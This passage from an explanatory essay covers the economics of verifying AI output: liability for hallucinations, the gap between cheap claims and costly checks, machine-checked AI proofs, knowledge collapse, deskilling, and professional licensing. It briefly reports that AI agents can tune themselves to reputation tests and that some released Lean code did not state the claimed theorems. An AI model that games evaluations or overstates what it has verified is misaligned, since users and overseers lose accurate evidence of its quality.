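where c is the cost of the check, h₀ and h₁ are the chances of a hallucination without and with it, V is what the customer's future business is worth to the firm, and δ is how much the firm values next period's money relative to today's. If δ is zero, as for a seller who will never meet the customer again, nobody checks. Competition cannot push the price all the way down to cost either, because a firm that makes no profit on its customers has nothing to lose by disappointing them.

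With the hospital's figures and δ = 0.95, the seller will run the $5 check as long as the hospital's future business is worth at least $35. But Iyidogan and Ozkes assume that customers notice every hallucination. If the hospital noticed only one error in ten, its future business would have to be worth about $350 for the seller to run the same check.

The paper's main result is that firms check answers more when more of their customers have a lot to lose from errors. Its conclusion is that law and medicine will get better-checked answers. Customers in those fields do care more about errors, but the model leaves out that they are also among the least likely to discover them.

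### When liability is enough

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) studies a doctor, lawyer or engineer who uses AI to decide whether to take a risky step, such as surgery. The expert can pay to check the AI's advice, but the check catches a hallucination only some of the time. The developer can spend money on accuracy, but nobody outside the company sees how much.

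An expert who is liable for harm checks the AI's advice exactly when checking is worthwhile. The numbers in one of the paper's examples imply that a liable expert would ignore an AI that is reliable less than about 14% of the time, trust one that is reliable more than about 89% of the time, and check favourable advice from one whose reliability is between those levels. With the same numbers, an expert who could pass liability to the developer would never check.

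Making the expert liable, however, leaves the developer with no incentive to improve accuracy, because it cannot charge more for an improvement that buyers can't see. Making the developer liable restores that incentive but distorts the expert's decisions. De Chiara and colleagues find that expert liability can be better only where it leads experts to check, and that developer liability is better once AI is accurate enough to make checks unnecessary. A compromise would free experts from liability if they had checked. But if courts could not see what a check had found, some experts would check only to avoid liability and go ahead even after finding a hallucination.

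The conflict disappears if everyone can observe the AI's accuracy. Buyers then pay for improvements, and expert liability leads to the right amount of both accuracy and checking.

### Turning credence goods into experience goods

A buyer who cannot judge a single answer may still be able to judge a supplier. A hospital that buys 1,000 answers could have a pharmacist review a random sample of 100. The pharmacist would find about 5 errors if the supplier checks its answers and about 20 if it doesn't, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The supplier then has a reason to check all 1,000, because it doesn't know which ones the pharmacist will review.

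Published test results from a certifier or public laboratory can help buyers judge quality when they cannot test a sample of answers themselves, though somebody has to pay for the testing. Quick tests can help users judge individual answers. For example, a record of tool calls that the agent cannot alter would let users see whether it searched their mailbox.

Past results are less informative about AI agents than about most suppliers. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, 2026) argues that agents can tune themselves to the test, that skill at one task often doesn't carry over to another, and that a good record may rest on anything from a quick automatic check to an expert review. Checking a sample of answers also requires someone who can recognise a wrong one. A pharmacist can look up a drug interaction, but a lawyer reviewing a legal opinion on a clause can only offer a second opinion if the clause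 never reaches court.

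## Cheap claims and expensive checks

A pharmacist who can recognise a wrong answer still needs time to check it, and an AI system can write many more answers in that time. People complained about this imbalance long before language models. In January 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini wrote that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. According to *bullshit asymmetry principle* (2019), he had just been reading Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* when he watched a journalist and the former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi attack each other on a talk show.

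The factor of ten is a rule of thumb, but examples are easy to find. A computer science journal published an article claiming to settle whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Two specialists then wrote a peer-reviewed article, *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* (Allender and Williams, 2025), to explain that the argument rested on an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms.

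### How many claims experts can check

Suppose experts have H hours a week for checking, N claims arrive each week, and a check takes h hours. The share of claims they can check is

share checked = H / (N × h),

up to a maximum of 1. With 100 expert hours and 5 hours a check, the experts can handle 20 claims a week. If 20 arrive, they check them all. If 200 arrive, they check one in ten. Halving the time per check raises that only to one in five, and 160 claims a week still go unchecked. To check all 200, the experts would have to finish each one in half an hour or find another 900 hours. The share holds steady only if the time per check falls as fast as the number of claims rises.

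Experts can do better by choosing what to check. If only 20 of the 200 claims affected anybody, and the experts knew which, 100 hours would still be enough. But sorting the claims at ten minutes each would use a third of those hours and leave time for only 13 checks.

### When writing stopped being a filter

AI also changes the mix of claims that experts receive. When a plausible report took a week to write, people with only a hunch seldom wrote one, so many careless claims never reached an expert. Suppose the original 20 claims came from careful authors and 90% were sound. AI then makes reports quick to write, and people submit another 180 careless claims, of which 40% are sound. Now 90 of the 200 claims are sound, or 45%.

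The two effects compound. The experts used to find both of the week's errors. Now there are 110, and if they check 20 claims at random, they will find about 11 and miss about 99. They can no longer use the quality of the writing to guess which claims to check, as maintainers of open-source software found when AI-written bug reports began arriving in bulk.

However, the old filter also stopped people with good ideas who lacked time, assistants or fluent English, and some of the new claims will come from these people.

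### The measurability gap

Catalini and colleagues build a model of the whole economy around this imbalance. They rank tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate, and give each task i a cost to automate and a cost to verify. In the simplified version of the model these are

c_A(i) = i / K and c_H(i) = w × t(i) / S.

K stands for computing power and the knowledge that AI can draw on, w for an expert's wage, and S for the expert's stock of experience. The remaining term, t(i), is the time it takes to find out whether an output is good. A compiler reports an error in milliseconds, while it may take years to learn that a venture capital investment was bad. Catalini and colleagues count that wait as a cost because whoever vouches for the output is responsible for it until then, even if the check itself takes an hour.

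A firm automates a task if c_A is below the wage w. It can afford to verify the task if c_H is below a budget B, the most that a check is worth to it. This gives four quantities:

- m_A, the share of tasks with c_A < w, which AI can do more cheaply than people;
- m_H, the share of tasks with c_H < B, which people can afford to verify;
- the measurability gap, Δm = m_A − m_H;
- the verifiable share, s_v, which is the share of tasks that meet both conditions.

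The two conditions divide work into four zones. The numbers below are invented, for an economy with 100 tasks.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: 40 | Runaway risk zone: 30 |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone: 10 | Pure tacit zone: 20 |

Here m_A is 70%, m_H is 50%, the gap is 20 points and the verifiable share, s_v, is 40%. The gap understates the problem because it subtracts the ten artisan tasks from the 30 tasks that AI can cheaply take over but nobody can afford to verify. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can be negative, and that the risk comes from the runaway zone, whose size is m_A − s_v.

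As K grows, m_A rises to 100%. If people can still afford to verify only 50 of the 100 tasks, AI will then do all 100, including 50 that they can't afford to check.

### Why a firm would skip the check

Suppose a firm can pay a person $100 to do a task reliably or use an AI for $2 (again, these figures are invented). One in 20 of the AI's answers causes $4,000 of harm, and a check that catches every error costs $150. The expected harm from an unchecked answer is therefore $200. If the firm bears a tenth of that, the unchecked AI costs it $22, compared with $100 for the person and $152 for the AI with a check. The firm will choose the unchecked AI, even though the total expected cost, including harm to others, is $202. It would choose the person only if it bore more than 49% of the harm.

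Catalini and colleagues call the resulting damage a "Trojan Horse" externality and write it as

X = (1 − τ)(1 − s_v)L,

where L is the amount of AI labour in use and τ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the AI's behaviour matches what people want. In this formula s_v means the verified share of the work that AI actually does, so in the 100-task example it is 40 out of 70, or 57%. If τ were 0.9, about 4% of AI work would be harmful.

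The model undervalues unchecked work because it counts only verified AI labour as productive, so a correct but unchecked answer adds nothing to output. But if one answer in 100 did $4,000 of harm, the unchecked AI would cost society an average of $42 per answer, still much less than the person. Deploying some AI without verification therefore makes sense for society as well as for the firm.

### What the model takes for granted

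Catalini and colleagues' core model is algebraic. They take wages, checking budgets and the growth of computing power as given and do not estimate the cost curves from data. Their most important assumption is that human checking stays slow. MIT Sloan's summary of the research, *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), describes the time a person needs to check complex work as "fixed by biology".

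The formula for c_H does not require this. Anything that reveals errors sooner lowers t(i), and the proof that AI outpaces human checking assumes that institutions stay fixed. Catalini himself expects some improvement. In the Farsight interview *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, he describes tools that would condense an AI agent's behaviour into a few signals, as a cockpit does for a pilot. Whether the gap widens depends on how fast such tools improve compared with the AI, which cannot be determined from the model.

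The bottleneck is also partly a matter of definition. Catalini and colleagues reclassify a check as execution once it becomes automatic, as when a program must pass a set of tests. They reserve "verification" for whatever machines cannot yet check, so it will always look slow. In one version of their model, AI can check AI cheaply, but they add a penalty because similar systems share errors. They also assume that expertise shrinks as AI takes over junior work.

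More expertise does not always make checks cheaper. In an extension of the model, wages rise faster than experience. If an expert with twice the experience earned 2.8 times as much, they would check faster, but each check would cost 40% more.

### Mathematics as a counterexample

The strongest evidence against the asymmetry comes from mathematics. A mathematician or an AI can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which every step must follow from earlier steps by fixed rules. A small program called a kernel then checks each step mechanically and rejects any proof with a gap, however persuasive the surrounding text is. Catalini and colleagues themselves cite mathematical proofs as a case of "easy verification", where people can confirm a result without understanding how the AI found it.

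In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. It holds that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs time of at least 2^(cn). OpenAI's algorithm needs roughly

2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

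for some constant C. The factor multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any c. A Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound came with the paper. Within days the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), that he had not verified the proof himself but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was dead. Allender and Williams had no such shortcut when they took apart the article about P and NP.

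In December, Anthropic's model Claude settled the invariant subspace problem in five pages, as Antipov (2026) reported in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*. The proof passed a machine check. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator, a kind of rule for moving the points of a space, must map some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. Claude constructed an operator on a Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional space with ordinary lengths and angles, that has no such subspace. Two preprints from 2023 had claimed the opposite, so both are wrong.

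*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) shows that an outsider now needs to take little on trust. The auditors rebuilt the proof without running Anthropic's scripts, passed it through three separately written checkers, and confirmed that it used only Lean's three standard axioms. They also made the statement false by deleting the word "closed", and the proof failed as expected.

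### What people still have to judge

A proof checker settles whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to check whether that statement means what the author says it does. Here, the auditors had to make sure that Claude's result was about Hilbert spaces. Per Enflo and Charles Read had already found counterexamples in the broader class of Banach spaces in the 1980s, so the same result for that class would not have been new.

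Such mismatches are common. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. For around 38 of these, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, according to a Xena Project post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026). One paper claimed to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code was only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw "with Lean code" might well have assumed that it did.

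Readers must also check the axioms, since a proof checker accepts them without proof. Mintpath's *p-neq-np-lean* contains a "machine-verified" proof that P does not equal NP, which rests on two added axioms. Arthanari (2026) claims the opposite in *Lean 4 Machine-Verified Proof of P = NP*. At least one of them is wrong, and readers can't tell which from the label "machine-verified".

Reading a statement is usually far less work than reading a proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release with 249 pages of mathematics but only twelve formal statements for a reader to compare with the claims. When an OpenAI model solved a problem about distances between points in May 2026, independent mathematicians checked it by hand and wrote a 19-page companion paper.

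The saving is largest for the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Claude's proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, and nobody can yet explain why it works. But Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) points out that Lean's shared library contained a reviewed definition of the hypothesis before the proof existed. Readers therefore don't have to worry that somebody tailored the statement to fit the proof. Andrew Sutherland, the mathematician who ran most of the checks, said he was more confident in this proof than in any other he had encountered.

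No checker can determine whether a result matters. Fortnow noted that the new 3-SAT algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, and that results which relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis may still be true, so somebody has to go through them. Somebody also has to go through OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. OpenAI estimated that each result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use, as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*. If a specialist needed 40 hours to digest one, the ratio of specialist hours to ChatGPT Pro hours would be about 13 to 1, close to Brandolini's. In Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), Fortnow expected this work to take a while.

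DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call the release "industrial pollution". They argue that a theorem becomes knowledge only after mathematicians have read, criticised and absorbed it, and that a flood of unreadable proofs will exhaust the attention this requires. Their argument is persuasive about understanding but weaker about truth, because a kernel can check a proof without using anyone's attention. People also find time for results they care about. Two researchers had posted simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis by the time Fortnow wrote about it, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported another a month later. Not all of the 372 problems will attract that much interest.

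### AI as a checker's tool

AI can make claims easier to check as well as easier to produce. According to Go Check Yourself, Anthropic credits Claude with both the invariant subspace paper and the Lean version of the proof, so the system that produced the claim also produced the means of checking it. AI can also help people sort through results. Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity that he had Claude build a webpage to make OpenAI's results in theoretical computer science easier to explore. An AI could also redo a calculation so that experts can focus mainly on where the two answers disagree, although a similar AI might repeat the original mistake.

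Machines can also help with refutation, the part that Brandolini complained takes more effort. Bernstein (2026) pointed to a computer-checked proof by three cryptographers about a proposed algorithm for a problem known as DCP. They proved that the computation the algorithm needs, divided by its probability of success, is at least 2^(n/9), which grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Anybody who doubts the refutation can run the checker, which should cut short the usual exchange of rebuttals.

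How much AI helps with checking depends on how much work it leaves for people. Suppose AI takes over four of the five hours in each check at no cost, and an expert still needs one hour to decide what the claim means and whether the evidence fits it. With 200 claims and 100 expert hours a week, the share checked rises from one in ten to one in two, and it cannot rise further unless experts spend less than an hour on each check.

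### Which claims stay expensive to check

The gap between the effort of making a claim and the effort of checking it is smallest where readers can insist on evidence that a machine can test. A mathematician can ignore any proof about P and NP that lacks Lean code with standard axioms and a recognised statement of the theorem. This requirement filters out bad proofs, as the effort of writing once did, because a sound kernel will reject a false theorem however fluent the text around it is. Much software can be checked in a similar way, as long as its tests cover what users need.

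How hard a claim is to check also depends on its form. If somebody claims that a 3-SAT formula has a solution and supplies it, a computer can confirm it in one pass. Nobody knows a comparably short way to confirm, for every formula without a solution, that none exists. Similarly, one working attack proves that a program is insecure, but establishing that it has no security holes is much harder.

Claims about the physical and social world are even harder to check, because the evidence often doesn't exist yet. For the dosing rule, AI could probably reread the cited studies and redo the arithmetic for a small fraction of the $50,000 the first stage cost. Testing the rule on past patients would also get cheaper, though a hospital would still have to grant access to its records. But AI couldn't shorten a six-month follow-up of new patients, and in that time an AI system could propose thousands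 of other rules.

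## Whether expertise still pays, and how professional colleges have sustained it

Following new patients for six months requires people who can design a study and tell a drug reaction from a worsening infection. These skills take years to learn, and people learn them partly because hospitals and patients will pay for them. If AI gives good advice in most cases, that pay may fall, and fewer people may learn enough to notice when the advice is wrong.

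### How good advice can thin out knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models this process. In the model, good decisions need both general knowledge, such as how the body clears an antibiotic, and case knowledge, such as how well one patient's kidneys work. Case knowledge is useless without general knowledge, since a kidney reading doesn't help someone who doesn't know how the body clears the drug.

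A doctor who studies a case learns about that patient and also adds a little to what the profession knows. The doctor benefits from understanding the case, while everybody shares the benefit of the added knowledge, and each contribution is too small for anyone to work harder for its sake. In the model, AI advice concerns only the case, so it replaces the doctor's own reason for studying.

The model measures knowledge by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of the error. Let X be the precision of general knowledge and Y the precision of case knowledge, with

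Y = s + λ₁e + A.

Here s is what a doctor knows about a case without trying, e is effort, λ₁ is how much effort teaches about the case, and A is the accuracy of the AI. Write P(x) for the chance that an estimate with precision x is close enough to the truth. If a decision succeeds only when both kinds of knowledge are good enough, the doctor's expected payoff is

U = P(X) × P(Y) − e^α/α,

where the last term is the cost of effort and α is greater than 1. The doctor works until a little more effort gains as much as it costs:

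λ₁ × P(X) × P′(Y) = e^(α−1).

Greater general knowledge raises the left-hand side and so encourages effort. A better AI raises Y, which reduces the gain from further study because P flattens out as precision grows.

General knowledge then changes from one period to the next according to

1/X(next) = 1/(X + λ₂ne) + D,

where n is the number of people who pool what they learn, λ₂ is how much their effort adds to the common stock, and D is how fast the world changes. New diseases and resistant bacteria make old knowledge less accurate, so a profession has to keep learning just to stay where it is.

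The table shows where this process settles for one set of invented numbers (s, λ₁ and λ₂ all equal to 1, α = 2, n = 100 and D = 0.25).

| AI accuracy, A | Effort, relative to no AI | General knowledge good enough | Case knowledge good enough | Decision succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 93% | 72% | 68% |
| 2 | 24% | 89% | 92% | 82% |
| 4 | 6% | 80% | 97% | 78% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 46% | 99.8% | 46% |

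A moderately accurate AI improves decisions a great deal. A very accurate one leaves doctors worse off than having no AI, even though its advice on each case is nearly perfect. Each doctor makes no mistake in skipping effort that the current patient doesn't need, but later doctors inherit less general knowledge as a result. Acemoglu and colleagues prove more generally that, as long as people start with some knowledge of their own cases, long-run welfare peaks at one level of AI accuracy and falls beyond it.

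### When knowledge collapses

In the table, general knowledge shrinks but never disappears. It can disappear only if people cut their effort sharply when the reward for it falls. In the model, the elasticity of effort is ε = 1/(α − 1), which is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. The critical value is 4, and in the example above it is only 1.

The number 4 comes from comparing how fast the effort people choose and the effort they need shrink as X approaches zero. When X is close to zero, P(X) is proportional to the square root of X, so the effort people choose is proportional to X^(ε/2). The effort needed to keep up with a changing world is proportional to X². If ε is above 4, the chosen effort shrinks faster than the needed effort, and a small stock of knowledge dwindles to nothing.

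With effort that elastic, the outcome depends on the AI's accuracy. Below a critical accuracy, a community keeps its general knowledge only if it starts above a tipping point, and otherwise loses all of it. More accurate AI raises the tipping point. Above the critical accuracy, every community eventually loses its general knowledge. The long-run stock of knowledge drops abruptly at the critical accuracy, so a community could look healthy just before a small improvement in AI pushed it into decline.

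Acemoglu and colleagues propose two kinds of remedy. The first is to pool human knowledge better, which raises welfare at every level of AI accuracy. The second is to make AI advice less accurate by adding noise. A regulator would suspend the advice until general knowledge had recovered, then allow it again up to the accuracy that maximises long-run welfare. This works only if the community still knows enough to recover while the advice is suspended. It may also leave little room for error, because in very large communities the best accuracy approaches 1/α of the critical accuracy, which is more than 80% since collapse requires α to be below 1.25.

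Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, doubt that anybody could enforce such a cap on accuracy. No developer wants to make its own product worse, accuracy is hard to define, and countries would struggle to check one another's compliance. A cap would also mean deliberately giving today's patients worse advice for the sake of future ones. Better pooling avoids both the enforcement problems and the harm to today's patients.

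The basic model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi consider this its most vulnerable assumption, citing AlphaFold, an AI system whose protein structure predictions are open to all biologists. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be an even clearer exception. When the model is extended so that AI does add knowledge, the stock of general knowledge no longer falls to zero, though more accurate case advice still reduces it. How much protection this gives depends on whether people can use what the AI adds, since a proof that nobody can explain does little to help a mathematician judge the next claim, even though it establishes a theorem.

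### Experts without successors

The people in the model are all alike and live for one period. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that real communities have older members whose main work is to preserve and correct what others know. Anthropologists have argued that grandmothers played this role in human evolution. Senior doctors who write textbooks and examine trainees do so for reputation or out of duty, and AI advice on individual cases doesn't remove those motives. Even a few such people would add a steady flow of general knowledge, which would keep the stock of that knowledge from reaching zero.

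This is a good objection to total collapse, but senior doctors retire, and all of them learned by doing junior work. Catalini and colleagues call the loss of that work the "missing junior loop". In their model, a society's stock of experience S changes at the rate

k × E^γ × (M + σV)^(1−γ) − rS,

where E is time spent studying, M is time spent on routine work and V is time spent in simulated practice. The realism of the simulation, σ, runs from 0 to 1. The weight γ says how much study matters compared with practice, k is a constant, and r is the rate at which experience is lost. Because study and practice multiply each other, a lecture course cannot fully replace a year on the wards.

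Suppose study and practice matter equally, and AI cuts a trainee's routine work from 20 hours a week to five. The inflow of experience halves, and the stock eventually halves too. But if 5% of experience disappears each year, the stock takes about 14 years to fall halfway to its new level, and for much of that time a hospital would still have plenty of experienced staff. Thirty hours a week of simulation half as realistic as real work could fill the gap. Trainees earned a salary for routine work, though, whereas somebody has to pay for simulated practice. Catalini and colleagues argue that simulation can bring people only up to the current frontier of knowledge, because a computer that can simulate a task perfectly can also automate it.

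Their second channel, the "codifier's curse", affects people who are already experts. Each time a pharmacist corrects an AI's dosing advice, the correction becomes training data for the next version. Suppose a field has 1,000 experts, and one correction reduces their combined future earnings by $500 (an invented figure). The expert who makes it loses 50 cents and will gladly do it for $100. The experts would be better off if they all refused, but anyone who refuses alone just loses the fee to another expert.

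The curse hurts experts' incomes, but it doesn't necessarily hurt society. If the AI learns to catch the errors the pharmacist caught, more people get their doses checked. The danger is that society still needs pharmacists for cases that nobody has yet corrected, while people have less reason to become pharmacists.

Catalini and colleagues also predict that the remaining checkers will earn more, because somebody has to take responsibility for AI's growing output and few people have the experience to do it. They expect these experts to work mainly in fields where failure is expensive for the company responsible, such as health care, finance and defence, which would leave other fields without them. They also think the experts might gather in a handful of large firms that can afford to insure AI's work.

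High pay for senior checkers should encourage young people to train, but a student cannot easily borrow against a career 15 years away, and a firm that trains a junior may lose that person to a rival. The premium also may not last, because in the same model wages for a task fall towards the cost of computing as soon as somebody finds a way to measure that task. Experienced checkers and junior posts could therefore both be scarce for years.

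### Fewer junior posts and doubtful recruits

Catalini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, as evidence that firms have begun to hire fewer juniors. The study used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. In its first version, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022, after allowing for shocks that hit whole firms. There was no similar fall among older workers in the same occupations.

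We would expect this pattern if AI were replacing junior work. But exposed occupations such as programming also faced higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom, and the study could not fully separate their effects from AI's. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who linked surveys of Danish workers to official records, found almost no effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours up to 2024. Neither study measured skill. A firm may hire fewer juniors and train them better, or keep all of them and give them only easy work.

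*Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions, which ran from September 17 to October 8, 2026. Of those asked, 69.9% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months.

In one respondent's example of the junior loop, an older student needed somebody to do simple but tedious calculations. That work led to the respondent's first paper, and the older student became a mentor. AI could do those calculations today. Another respondent feared that universities would buy a professor $2,000 of AI use instead of paying $40,000 a year for a postdoc. A third thought it equally plausible that mathematics would need more people to keep up with AI.

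The survey is a poor guide to how many will leave. It spread through mailing lists, group chats and word of mouth, so people worried about AI may have been more likely to answer, and Brandenberger and colleagues describe it as an informal temperature check. It also counts a fall from 90% to 85% the same as a fall from 90% to 10%. Almost everyone answered before OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts on October 6, and the release may have changed some minds. Even mistaken expectations matter, though, because a student who leaves mathematics in 2026 will not be available to check proofs in 2036.

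### Doctors with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and those who find them more often prevent more cancers. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting growths in late 2021. The centres switched it on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

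In the three months before the AI arrived, the 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unassisted examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 unassisted examinations, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The second group's patients were also slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. However, they had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation, time trends and other changes in the patient mix as possible explanations. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor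 of clinical AI, likewise warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the drop. Doctors found about the same number of advanced adenomas, the kind that matters most, per examination as before.

A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

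| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped inexperienced doctors while they were using it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither inexperienced nor experienced doctors did significantly better or worse afterwards than before. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate was 0.69, below that interval, so a lasting effect of that size looks unlikely, although the two studies measured different things.

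Timing may explain the difference, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may be temporary, more like a habit of waiting for the alert than a loss of ability. Their trial also has gaps, because three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and doctors may improve for other reasons over nearly two years. The second problem also affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady after the system arrived. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called it a reassuring signal.

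None of these studies followed the group that the missing junior loop concerns, doctors who had trained with AI from the start. Nor did the studies test whether doctors could tell when the AI was wrong. A doctor might find as many polyps as ever without AI and still accept its mistakes when using it.

### Why professionals may keep learning

Whether knowledge collapses in the model depends on the elasticity of effort, which nobody has measured. Kallel and El Louadi expect it to be low among doctors, lawyers and engineers, who have licences and reputations to protect and may be taken to court over their mistakes. Acemoglu and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where years of compulsory training set a minimum level of effort. The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of their work, describes learning in such professions as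 "sticky".

Requiring a minimum level of effort can make a large difference. Suppose the doctors in the earlier example had to put in at least half the effort they would make without AI. At the highest accuracy in the table, general knowledge would then be good enough 92% of the time instead of 46%, and decisions would also succeed 92% of the time. The best result from a cap on accuracy is about 82%. The effort requirement does better because doctors keep the excellent advice and the profession keeps learning. This assumes that compulsory effort teaches as much as voluntary effort, which may not be true, since people can click through an online training module without learning much.

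A professional college can impose such a duty, but no single hospital would, because most of the benefit goes to other hospitals. A college here is a membership body that sets standards for an occupation, usually by writing its curriculum and examining its recruits. Mathematicians have no equivalent body and need no licence to practise, so the number of trained mathematicians depends largely on how many posts universities fund.

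### How a college pays for skills

In Britain, the General Medical Council licenses doctors, while medical royal colleges write specialist curricula and run examinations. The Royal College of Physicians, founded in London in 1518, and its sister colleges in Edinburgh and Glasgow jointly run a three-part examination that doctors normally pass before becoming specialists in fields such as cardiology.

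The money comes from several places. Candidates pay well over £1,000 in fees for the three parts of the exam. Qualified members pay annual subscriptions, which support work on standards that also benefits non-members. Mancur Olson explained that associations overcome this kind of free-riding by offering something only members can have, such as a respected title. Hospitals employ trainees in supervised posts, with public funds covering part of the cost, so trainees earn a salary while they learn on real patients.

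Licensing provides part of the financial reward for expertise. It keeps out people who haven't qualified, which raises the earnings of those who have. Economists call this extra income a rent. Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger found in 2013 that licensed workers in the United States earned about 18% more than similar unlicensed workers. The prospect of this rent makes it worthwhile for doctors to spend years learning skills that patients cannot judge. Without licensing, a doctor who had skipped the training could charge the same fees, and the lemons problem would return.

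An entrance examination cannot show whether a doctor is still good 20 years later. Professions use clinical audit to check this, in which hospitals record what they did for each patient and compare it with a standard. Two British specialist societies launched the National Hip Fracture Database in 2007, and the Royal College of Physicians later took over running it. Hospitals report, among other things, how soon each patient had surgery and whether a specialist in the care of older people saw them, and the database publishes the results for each hospital.

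Neuburger and colleagues evaluated the audit in 2015 using hospital records gathered separately from it. In the four years before the launch, the share of hip fracture patients in England who died within 30 days fell from 11.5% to 10.9%. In the next four years it fell to 8.5%, and the share who had early surgery rose from about 55% to 71%. The audit probably contributed to these improvements, but the evaluation could not isolate its effect because other hospital care was changing too. From 2010 the government also paid English hospitals a bonus for each patient whose care met a set of standards, at first £445 and later £1,335. For 60,000 patients a year, the larger bonus would cost about £80 million. Audit data allowed the government to pay for good care that patients could not have recognised, but the payments cost the public far more than most professional bodies could raise from their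 members.

Audit also makes new questions easier to answer. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial used data that doctors were already entering in Gastronet, a national quality registry. Without it, Pedersen and colleagues would have had to set up a way to record 5,000 examinations before they could study how AI affects skill.

### What closed professions cost

In *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963), Kenneth Arrow argued that many of medicine's unusual features, including licensing and the expectation that doctors put patients before profit, exist because patients cannot judge treatment. He also recognised that strict entry rules reduce the supply of doctors and deprive patients of cheaper, less qualified care that some might prefer.

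Hayne Leland formalized the trade-off in 1979. Minimum standards can solve a market's lemons problem, but a profession that sets its own standard will tend to set it too high, because scarcity benefits existing members and hurts newcomers. Members also judge complaints against one another, and they may protect a colleague whose mistakes they could have made themselves.

Later research has found that licensing brings both benefits and harms. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson and colleagues, 2020) found that licensing midwives cut deaths among mothers by roughly 7% in American states and cities that began doing so between 1900 and 1940. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2023) examined occupations that only some states license. It estimated that licensing reduced the total value workers and customers got from these occupations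 by about 12%, and that workers bore most of the loss through the training required. The estimate does not apply to occupations that every state licenses, such as surgery, but it suggests that licensing many new kinds of AI checker could easily do more harm than good.

AI strengthens the case for professional duties but also makes them easier to abuse. A college could insist on human review long after it had stopped catching errors, because its members earn money from it. Those members are poorly placed to judge when the review has stopped working. Published audit results would help outsiders judge, if they compared patients whose care included the review with patients whose care didn't.

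### Rules for members who use AI

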